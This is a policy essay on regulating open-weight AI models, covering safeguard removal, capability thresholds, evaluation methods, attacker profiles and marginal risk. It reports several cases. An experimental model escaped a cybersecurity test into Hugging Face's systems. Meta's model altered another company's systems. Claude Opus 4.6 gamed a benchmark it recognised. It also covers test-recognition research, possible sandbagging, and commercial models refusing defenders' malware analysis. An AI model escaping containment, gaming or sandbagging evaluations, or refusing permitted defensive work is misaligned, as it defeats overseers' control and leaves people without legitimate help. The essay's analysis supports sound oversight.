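Many models stripped of their refusals are probably not very dangerous. In the survey by 10a Labs, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. Removing the refusals from a model that contains little information about weapons gives an attacker little help.

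Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its own open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions offered no new help and performed about as well as existing open models. The company had an interest in that result, although it also hired four outside organisations to test the models before release. It accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard, and it published the weights because even without refusals the models seemed to add little to what people could already download.

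Defenders also gain from open weights, sometimes because the models come with fewer restrictions. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

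Hosts could solve part of this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted service. Some do, but Hanna Foerster, a researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive capabilities find such access much harder to get. Open weights also let an organisation investigate an attack without sending sensitive data to another company.

Tse and colleagues count these benefits under societal resilience. They say the net effect depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than open models become more capable and reach attackers. Thinking Machines would give defenders early access to a hosted version so that they can patch their systems before the weights come out. That plan works only if the developer delays publishing the weights, which is a reason to treat the two kinds of release differently.

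### Should removable safeguards count at all?

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the possibility of removing a safeguard is no reason to leave it out. MacCarthy is responding to the view that there is little point in requiring safeguards or safety reviews for open models, which some people hold because refusals are easy to remove and bad actors will use stripped versions anyway.

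One of his arguments is that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). This is only partly convincing, because distillation produces a separate model and leaves the host's safeguards in place, and a host that offers fine-tuning can monitor what its customers do.

MacCarthy's argument about ordinary use is stronger. During a cybersecurity test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the successor less rigorously just because people will be able to download it. Most of them will presumably leave its safeguards in place, and a model that misbehaves during ordinary work can do damage without anyone intending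 it.

Reviewers would therefore need to test an open model both as released, to assess the risk of accidents among people who don't modify it, and after determined efforts to modify it, to assess the risk of misuse.

MacCarthy would also ban models that fail their review, though he thinks a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea. He answers the objection that bad actors would download banned models anyway by arguing that they would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and that US law can reach both. The concentration that 10a Labs found among redistributors gives his argument some support. The argument applies better to the largest models than to small ones, which people can share privately and run at home. MacCarthy concedes that facilities outside US jurisdiction would be a problem and proposes cooperation with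 China.

### A lower threshold for open release

A capability test can take account of removable refusals without a separate rule about them. Let h_host be the best score that an attacker can get through the hosted service, and h_open the best score with the weights in hand. The regulator would restrict hosted release if

h_host(M, b*) ≥ T_host

and open release if

h_open(M, b*) ≥ T_open, where T_open < T_host.

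The score h_open already includes whatever an attacker gains by removing the refusals. The lower threshold covers what the score leaves out, namely that more people can use the model unobserved and that nobody can withdraw it.

Suppose T_host is 50 and T_open is 40. A model that gives an attacker 25 through its host and 45 with the weights could run as a hosted service, but its developer could not publish it. A model that gives an attacker 55 even through its host would fail both tests. This matches the distinction in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) between models that might enable acute misuse if released openly and models that might pose major risks however their developers deploy them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes something similar, with release conditions that get stricter as models become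 more capable.

A modifiability test would add little to this. TamperBench found a successful attack on every model it tried, so such a test would hardly distinguish one open model from another. Passing the test also would not remove the reasons for a lower threshold. A capable model's refusals might withstand every known attack on the day of release, only for someone to find a better attack six months later. A host could then repair its model, but the developer of an open model could not repair the copies already in circulation.

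The right gap between the thresholds for open weights and hosted models is still a guess. It should be wide if hosts detect misuse quickly and close jailbreaks for good, and narrow if attackers soon find new ones. Most of the evidence is in hosts' own records of attacks and how long each took to stop.

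## Can dangerous capability be measured well enough to base a rule on it?

Tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a modified model scores above the threshold T on realistic tasks, officials have good grounds for stopping its release. If it scores below T, the testers may have failed to draw out its full capability. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is much easier to check. But developers need less of it each year to reach the same capability, so it is better for choosing which models to test than for deciding which to restrict.

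### Why key length was easier to use

Key length is a single number that a company can print in a specification, and officials in the 1990s could confirm the algorithm with an encrypted test message. Key length also put an upper limit on what officials feared, the difficulty of breaking a cipher, because finding an n-bit key takes at most 2ⁿ guesses.

Models have no single measure equivalent to key length. A model's capability covers thousands of tasks, and it may be expert at one and hopeless at the next. Testers find out only by having it attempt them, and the result is a lower limit, since someone else may get more out of the same model. Regulators therefore can't trust a low score to rule out dangerous capability the way they could trust a short key length to rule out strong encryption.

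Encryption and AI models both have good and bad uses. This hardly affected how encryption was measured, because the same key protects a bank and a smuggler equally well. With a model, however, testers have to decide which skills count as dangerous, and most of those skills also have legitimate uses. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests biology tasks that require both scientific knowledge and software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In a real laboratory, one model wrote and ran instructions that made a robot assemble DNA. That skill could speed up medical research, but also let someone with less training attempt something harmful.

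Technical progress also makes a limit on key length stricter and a limit on compute looser. Faster computers make a 64-bit key easier to break, while better training methods get more capability from the same compute.

### How training compute drifts

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate a model's training compute as

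6 × N × D,

where N is its number of weights and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The developer can work this out before training starts, and officials can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran.

The three economists compared compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. A government that only wants to identify the models likely to be the best in the world can therefore do quite well by checking which models used the most compute.

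But a capability test has to identify every model above a fixed level, and compute is a much worse measure for that. The compute needed to reach one fixed MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. Even within one company, the more efficient models were about 41 times as compute-efficient as the less efficient ones.

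Bengio and colleagues say that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 performs better. They estimate that efficiency generally improves by a factor of two to six each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, with the compute needed for a given capability halving every two months. MIRI campaigns for strict limits on AI, but its figure is not far outside Epoch AI's range.

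The estimates vary so much partly because few companies publish their training compute and partly because benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone drafting a rule. Suppose it takes 10²⁵ operations today to train a model that reaches T. To keep catching such models, officials would have to lower the limit as follows.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after one year | Limit after three years |
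|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10²³ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

After three years, the highest and lowest limits differ by a factor of more than 15,000. Officials could lower the limit too slowly and miss dangerous models, or too fast and cover a great many harmless ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) also warns that training could eventually need so little compute that it moves to small clusters nobody monitors.

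There is some evidence that the drift is slower for certain skills. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores developers could get from a given pre-training budget. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from older models still held for newer ones. In mathematics, the same budget kept producing better results. Officials would need to know whether hacking and biology behave more like mathematics or the four stable benchmarks, which this study doesn't settle.

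Developers and users can also make models more capable without much more training. A model can use more computation on each answer, which *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as the main way the leading systems now gain capability. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's capability with 3% of its training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it barely changes a model's total training compute even when it changes what the model will do.

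A compute limit can still spare most developers from testing. A regulator could require a full evaluation above the limit and a few cheap automated tests somewhat below it, to catch unusually efficient models. Using compute to choose which models to test is much easier than using it alone to judge whether a model is dangerous.

### What a worst-case evaluation involves

To measure h(M, b*) directly, testers choose a threat scenario and decide what resources the attacker has. They modify the model as that attacker might, test it against people or existing tools, and compare the result with T. Proud and Fram write the target of such a test as a maximum. In simplified form,

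h(M, b*) = max s(a(M), f),

where a is any attack that costs no more than b*, f is any way of posing the task, and s is the resulting score.

A fair number of developers don't test modified versions of their models. Casper and colleagues found that gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, although Thinking Machines has also tested versions of its models that it trained not to refuse requests. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before any open release.

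### Choosing the attacker

A model that is useless to one attacker may be decisive for another, yet developers often don't say which attackers they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) examines the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. Magic's policy describes the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute. Other policies refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Most of the companies with detailed descriptions keep their models closed. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have published little of this kind, although they can't correct a mistake after release.

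Zhang, who wrote the paper as a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels. Two of his examples show how much attackers can differ.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Can run their own copy of a model | Can build workflows around models |
| Knowledge of the field | Enough to plan an approach | Enough to follow instructions |
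| Organisation | Works alone | About five people with an informal leader |
| Facilities | Shared university laboratory | Their own equipment and tools |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to a week |

The researcher already knows the biology, so a quiz on biological facts would be a poor test of how much a model helps. Zhang suggests testing how much it helps experts with planning instead. The criminal group lacks knowledge of its targets, so testers should measure how much the model speeds up research on those targets.

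Money alone is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's budget. The researcher has less than a tenth of the $10,000 in the earlier example, but has training, a laboratory and months to spare. Past attacks also varied widely in cost. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million making sarin. A b* of $10,000 covers many ordinary plots but not the groups that have come closest to mass killing with such weapons.

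### How modifiability comes back in

The attacker's budget brings ease of modification back into the capability test. Let c(M) be the smallest budget at which h(M, b) reaches T. The test restricts the model if

c(M) ≤ b*.

c(M) includes the cost of removing safeguards, so a durable safeguard raises c(M) by what it costs the attacker to defeat. Suppose an attacker can strip a model's refusals for $200 and then needs $1,500 of computing to reach T, so c(M) is $1,700. If better safeguards raised the cost of stripping to $20,000, c(M) would be $21,500. The model would then pass if b* were $10,000, but not if it were $50,000.

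This calculation includes the cost of modification for every attacker, but anyone who downloads a copy with the safeguards already removed needs only the $1,500. The budget for modifying the model should therefore match that of the most capable person likely to share the result, while the budget for using the model can match that of the attacker in the scenario.

Attackers can also do more with a model as time passes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys more than three times as much computing after three years to use on the same weights. People also find better ways to fine-tune models and connect them to tools. Anyone testing a model on the day of release has to allow for these gains, because nobody can withdraw the model later.

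### Getting the model's best work

Even without deliberate underperformance, a model can score badly if testers stop it too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave leading models far more tokens per task than testers usually allow and let them make repeated attempts. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute.

| Test | Usual limit | Higher limit | Average gain |
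|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

More tokens don't always help, but they clearly did in cybersecurity. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Zhang quotes a price of $3 per million output tokens for the open model Kimi K2.5, so 50 million tokens would cost an attacker at most $150. A government that tested such a model with a small token allowance could seriously underestimate what someone with $10,000 could do with it.

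Some of these gains depended on feedback. In the hacking tests, the software signaled when a model had succeeded. A real hacker can usually tell too, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may not learn for weeks whether the instructions were right. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a function of computing used rather than as a single score, which amounts to plotting part of the curve h(M, b).

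Scoring rules can cause similar errors. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) examines a cybersecurity test in which a model that runs out of messages scores zero, even for stages it has already completed. When 26 models had as many messages as they needed, the two best open-weight models scored as high as or higher than the two strongest closed ones. One of the open-weight models did so at less than a tenth of the cost.

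### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 746 conversations and working sessions, some from tests and others from real use. It scored each model by how often it would rate a random test example as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed model families.

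The experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked to. It doesn't show that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result, though both are possible. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts a case Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and used that knowledge to get around the task. Such cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that deliberately did badly would be more dangerous for a release decision, because officials could mistake its poor score for a lack of ability.

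Testers who have the weights can partly guard against this by training the model on the dangerous tasks and rewarding success, which should make it harder for the model to hold back. This is another reason to test a modified model, although nobody has shown that such training always works.

### From test scores to real harm

A model that scores high on written questions may not give much practical help. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then tested whether models of that generation could help beginners in a laboratory.

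Researchers randomly assigned 153 people to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models whose safety filters were switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, although the AI group got further through many of the intermediate steps.

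The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A regulator would conclude from that study that models help beginners a great deal, but might conclude from the laboratory trial that they hardly help at all.

The laboratory trial is closer to the real hazard, but so few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If the law set T at a doubling of a beginner's chances, this trial could not show whether the models had reached it, even with 39 sessions per participant.

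The 2025 result may also be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Both articles are good reasons not to treat the 2025 result as permanent, though neither proves that a new trial would find a large effect.

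### Deciding where the score falls

Weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance and later improvements all make a score too low. Cheating and easy questions can make it too high, but these errors don't cancel out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Similarly, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

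A regulator could respond by restricting models that score somewhat below T. Suppose T is 50 and a model scores 42. A gain as large as the one on FrontierMath would take it to about 54, so a margin of 12 points would be reasonable if testers had used a small token budget. A smaller margin would be enough if they had increased the budget until the model's scores stopped rising. Developers would therefore have a reason to test thoroughly, because doing so would reduce the margin.

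A test of how easily safeguards can be removed has the same uncertainty, because someone may always find a better attack. The difficulty of measuring dangerous capability is therefore a weak reason to prefer a modifiability test.

### Small developers and disputed evidence

Rules of this kind could favour large companies. A test that imitates an attacker with $10,000 costs roughly that much, which most companies able to train a capable model can afford. Many of them can't afford to imitate an attacker with $1 million or more, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Trials with people are even harder to run. Before releasing its open model Beam, Reflection compared how much Beam and Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small, included no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant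 result.

A rule need not make every developer pay for testing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. They consider size an imperfect guide to risk, but it is good enough to exempt many small models from an expensive evaluation. A government institute could test the rest itself.

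Outside testing can also be quick. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that included a version of the model without biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. This schedule was fast enough for a commercial launch but left no time for an eight-week laboratory trial.

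More troubling, an authority could block a release on evidence that reasonable experts dispute. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies with 8 to 153 participants. Some found no significant help from AI, and others found that it multiplied performance by two to four. An official or company that wanted a particular answer could pick a study that supported it.

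Zhang's remedy is to require testers to publish the attacker's profile and the test design before seeing any results, as medical researchers do with drug trials. An independent body would check that they kept to the plan. People could still disagree about which attackers matter, but testers could not quietly change the profile after seeing the results.

Without common rules, release decisions are arbitrary in a different way. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and outsiders can't verify either company's tests. Waiting for conclusive evidence is also risky, because the evidence may arrive only after thousands of people have the weights.

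Publishing all the evidence would not be safe either, because good test questions about weapons can help an attacker. Some of it would have to stay secret, as President Clinton's evidence on foreign encryption did in 1996. Unlike in 1996, independent auditors could see the questions and answers, and a developer could ask them to repeat the test before a refusal became final.

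## Is a release acceptable if equal capability is already available?

If people can already download an equally capable model, blocking a new one prevents little harm, which can be a good reason to allow the release even if both models are dangerous. But a rule that compares each new model with the best one available can also let dangerous capability spread in small steps, because each release that passes raises the baseline officials use to judge the next.

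### Marginal risk and the case for release

Marginal risk is roughly an attacker's best score with the new model minus their best score without it, or h(M, b) − A(b) in the notation for the three tests. Zhang cites Kapoor and colleagues (2024) for the concept. Suppose a new model would let an attacker with $10,000 score 62. The release adds 2 points if the attacker could already score 60, but 42 points if they could otherwise score only 20.

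The case for release is strongest when an equally capable model is already available. Anyone who wanted to misuse the blocked model can use the available one, so the ban prevents no attacks but still deprives honest users of a model. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that weights cost almost nothing to copy and have already spread around the world. In Stout's view, trying to keep them from China would deny Chinese laboratories little, while burdening safety research and cheap defensive tools everywhere.

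The argument is especially difficult for the United States because it can't order foreign companies to stop publishing models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report that treats Chinese AI as a threat to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. Blocking an American model might push ordinary users towards a foreign model that refuses fewer requests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the safeguards of the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

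MacCarthy answers that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would be as reluctant to use them as anything else on the dark web. That is probably true, but ordinary companies are not the main worry. The ban would do more to prevent accidents than to stop determined attackers, who would still have the other model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models limits how much a single release is likely to add. Releasing the weights of the best closed model would raise the capability of open models by the whole gap, while releasing a model no better than existing open ones would add little.

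Recent estimates put open-weight models about two to ten months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind on that date. These figures exclude models that companies have not made publicly available, so the gap with the best models in existence is probably larger.

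Other measures mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for January to May 2026, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones, possibly because developers tune their models, deliberately or otherwise, to the questions they can see. A developer who wanted to show that a new model was no better than existing ones could choose benchmarks that supported this, so officials would do better to use private questions.

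For a rule about misuse, the gap between open and closed models on harmful tasks matters more than the gap in general capability. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.AI, is six to seven months behind.

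General scores can mislead here. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on another index at its launch in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. But Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). If this reduced the model's hacking ability, another company could not use Kimi K3.1 Pro to justify releasing an equally capable general model without cutting the hacking data.

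A second model can add capability even if it scores the same as the first on the same harmful tasks. Suppose two models each complete 50 tasks out of 100 but have only 35 in common. Someone with both models can complete 65. Officials would need to compare results task by task and count what people can do with all the available models together.

### What Kimi K3 added

The release of Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, raised the level of hacking capability available in open models. When UK AISI and CAISI tested models on writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model for hacking in June, scored 24%. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

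Whether that counts as marginal risk depends on the baseline. Kimi K3 added 8 percentage points and six steps over other open models, but nothing over the best closed models, which averaged 28.5 steps.

A fair baseline would include whatever an attacker can get from a hosted model, by jailbreaking it or by asking innocent-looking questions, before the host steps in. That is more than nothing but less than 28.5 steps, because the two institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for the test, and ordinary customers can't do that. If officials counted hosted models at full strength, almost every open model would pass for as long as open models trailed closed ones. They would also be ignoring the reasons for treating open and closed models differently.

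### Posted online and usable in practice

A model can be free to download but too large for most people to run. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, before counting working memory. Few people own such a machine. Others can rent one, but the cloud company would then have a customer record and possibly a payment to trace.

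A smaller model can be a real addition even if it is no more capable than one already available. For example, a large open model might already be online when a developer wants to publish an equally capable small one that runs on a home computer.

| Attacker's budget | Best score with the large model | Score with the small model | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| $50,000 | 60 | 55 | 0 |

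The small model would give people with $1,000 most of the capability that previously took much more money. Officials who looked only at the larger budget would conclude that the model added nothing, so an availability test has to compare the two curves at every budget that matters.

The hardware barrier is also temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI's performance within a year or less. For some harmful tasks, cost is hardly a barrier now. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, using security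 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

The need for skill and equipment matters more in biology, where someone who downloads a model still needs a laboratory. But this need limits what people can do with the new model as much as with the old one, so it lowers both h and A. It makes a release less dangerous, but it isn't evidence that an equally capable model is already usable.

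GLM-5.3 is another example of how the answer depends on the attacker. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI made the model better at coding and long tasks solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, which people could already download. A team with Z.AI's expertise and computing power could in principle have done the same. The release may therefore have added little for such a team, but it added much more for someone who could only run a finished model.

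### How far the comparison with encryption holds

The comparison with encryption is most convincing for copies of files that are already public, because nobody can recall encryption software or model weights that thousands of people have. Blocking one more website from hosting the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would inconvenience some users but would not remove the model from anyone who already had it. The US government used similar reasoning in 2011, when it stopped controlling some encryption software that anyone could already download.

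That reasoning applies to identical copies, but a new model is a different product. It also differs from a new encryption program in ways that weaken the case for release.

An encryption algorithm does the same thing in every product that uses it correctly, so officials can confirm from the specifications that two programs using AES with 256-bit keys offer the same nominal strength. Publishing the second program hardly changes what people can hide. But two AI models with the same number of weights may have very different abilities, so officials have to test whether they are equal, and that testing is difficult.

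Encryption also has a practical limit. A 128-bit key is already too long for anyone to find by trying every possible key. Once strong ciphers are public, later releases give ordinary users almost no extra secrecy, even if their keys are longer. Models have not reached a similar limit. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and the best closed models were much better than Kimi K3.

A cipher can only get weaker over time, as people find better attacks. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on newer encryption methods, including one that describes how a quantum computer could attack two recent standards more efficiently. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the result poses no immediate threat. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) describes separate, unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic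 that led America's National Security Agency to urge a faster move to those newer methods. For a government that fears strong encryption, such discoveries make a past release of a cipher less dangerous, whereas a published model usually becomes more useful to an attacker over time.

Encryption and language models also differ in their benefits. Encryption protects the people who use it. It secures everyday banking, shopping and bill payments, as Ben-Sasson (2026) points out in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* When more people use it, thieves have fewer unprotected messages to read. A copy of a language model protects people only if someone uses it for defence.

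People also use open models for defence, so this difference is one of degree. Stout argues that models running on people's own machines may be the only affordable way to detect phishing and check security logs across billions of devices. This argument is good for cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same skill to find a flaw and fix it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that helps someone make a virus does not provide everyone else with a vaccine.

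### How availability grows with each release

Under an availability test, each more capable release raises the limit for the next one. Suppose a rule allows a model if it scores no more than 5 points above the best model already available, which currently scores 40. Ten developers then release models one after another, each scoring 3 points higher than the last, so the tenth scores 70. Every release passes, though together they add 30 points. The rule would have blocked a single release that went from 40 to 70.

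A developer could deliberately stay within the limit by releasing a model in stages. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points on the exploit test, which would exceed a 5-point limit. If Moonshot had first published an intermediate version that scored 28%, each release would have added 4 points and both would have passed.

Small steps are also common without any such trick. In Epoch AI's table of general scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 has 146.5 points (December 2025), Kimi K2.5 has 148.2 (January 2026), GLM-5.1 has 149.9 (early April) and Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 (two weeks later). Each step is less than 2 points, but the three add up to about 5, more than half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The steps are also smaller than the measurement error. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so an official could not have told confidently whether that release added 2 points or none.

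The argument that restraint is futile can create the same problem among developers. Each of seven companies can truthfully tell its government that the other six will publish anyway. If all seven accept the argument, the level of available capability keeps rising, though it would have stayed the same if they had all held back. MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China to address this problem.

Hosted models can also contribute to the capability that is already openly available. Stout reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. If so, a closed model helped produce an open model that developers can now cite as already available.

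### Three remedies

A government could stop the drift by measuring every model against a baseline from a fixed date, by capping the total that all approved releases may add, or by setting an absolute threshold. The table shows the result of each remedy for the same ten models and for a second case, in which a foreign developer outside the government's reach has already published a model that scores 60 and a domestic developer wants to publish one that scores 58.

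| Rule | How many of the ten pass | Highest score released | Domestic model at 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 5 points above the best available model | 10 | 70 | Release |
| No more than 5 points above the level of 40 on a fixed date | 1 | 43 | Restrict |
| No more than 5 points each and 12 points in total from approved releases | 4 | 52 | Release |
| Score below 50 | 3 | 49 | Restrict |

A fixed baseline is simple and stops the drift, but it goes out of date. After the foreign release, it blocks a domestic model that adds nothing to what people can already get. Officials could update the baseline for foreign releases, but if they also counted releases they had approved themselves, the drift would start again.

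The cumulative cap handles the foreign release better, because it counts only what approved models add. But it treats all points alike, even though twelve points may matter a great deal if the best available model scores 45 and may not matter if it scores 10. It also rewards haste, because the first four developers use up the allowance and the fifth has to hold back a model that adds no more than theirs did.

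An absolute threshold is the only one of the three that depends on whether the model is dangerous. Özcan and colleagues favour something close to it, a tiered system for deciding whether a model at a given level of capability can be released safely under current conditions. The drawback of an absolute threshold is that it stops the domestic model at 58 while people go on using the foreign one at 60.

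A narrow exception would fix most of that. The government could allow a model above the threshold if it gave attackers nothing beyond what they could already get, at any relevant budget and on any relevant group of tasks. The permitted increase would have to be zero, because any positive allowance would bring back the drift. Measurement errors are large enough that two models that seem equal may not be, so a developer would need to show that its model was clearly weaker than what was already available. Amazon's Ergo might have been a candidate on general ability. It scored 323 on the index that Raschka used, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had already been online for almost four weeks, scored 337. These scores don't establish how the two models compare on hacking or biology.

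### Available now or available soon

Developers can also argue that somebody will publish an equal model within months. This argument is weaker, because a control would still delay access to the capability. If an equal model would appear in four months and 100 people a month would misuse the one under review, holding it back prevents up to 400 cases of misuse.

The delay also gives defenders time to act. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before the same capability spreads without safeguards. Security researchers in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* similarly suggest that companies patching their software with closed models may keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. Z.AI itself delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become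 better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

A delay of a few months is more useful in some fields than in others. A software company can fix many flaws in four months if its customers install the updates, but four months is much less useful for building vaccine factories. If defenders do nothing with the time, the delay only postpones the harm, and users wait longer for the benefits.

### Futile and harmless

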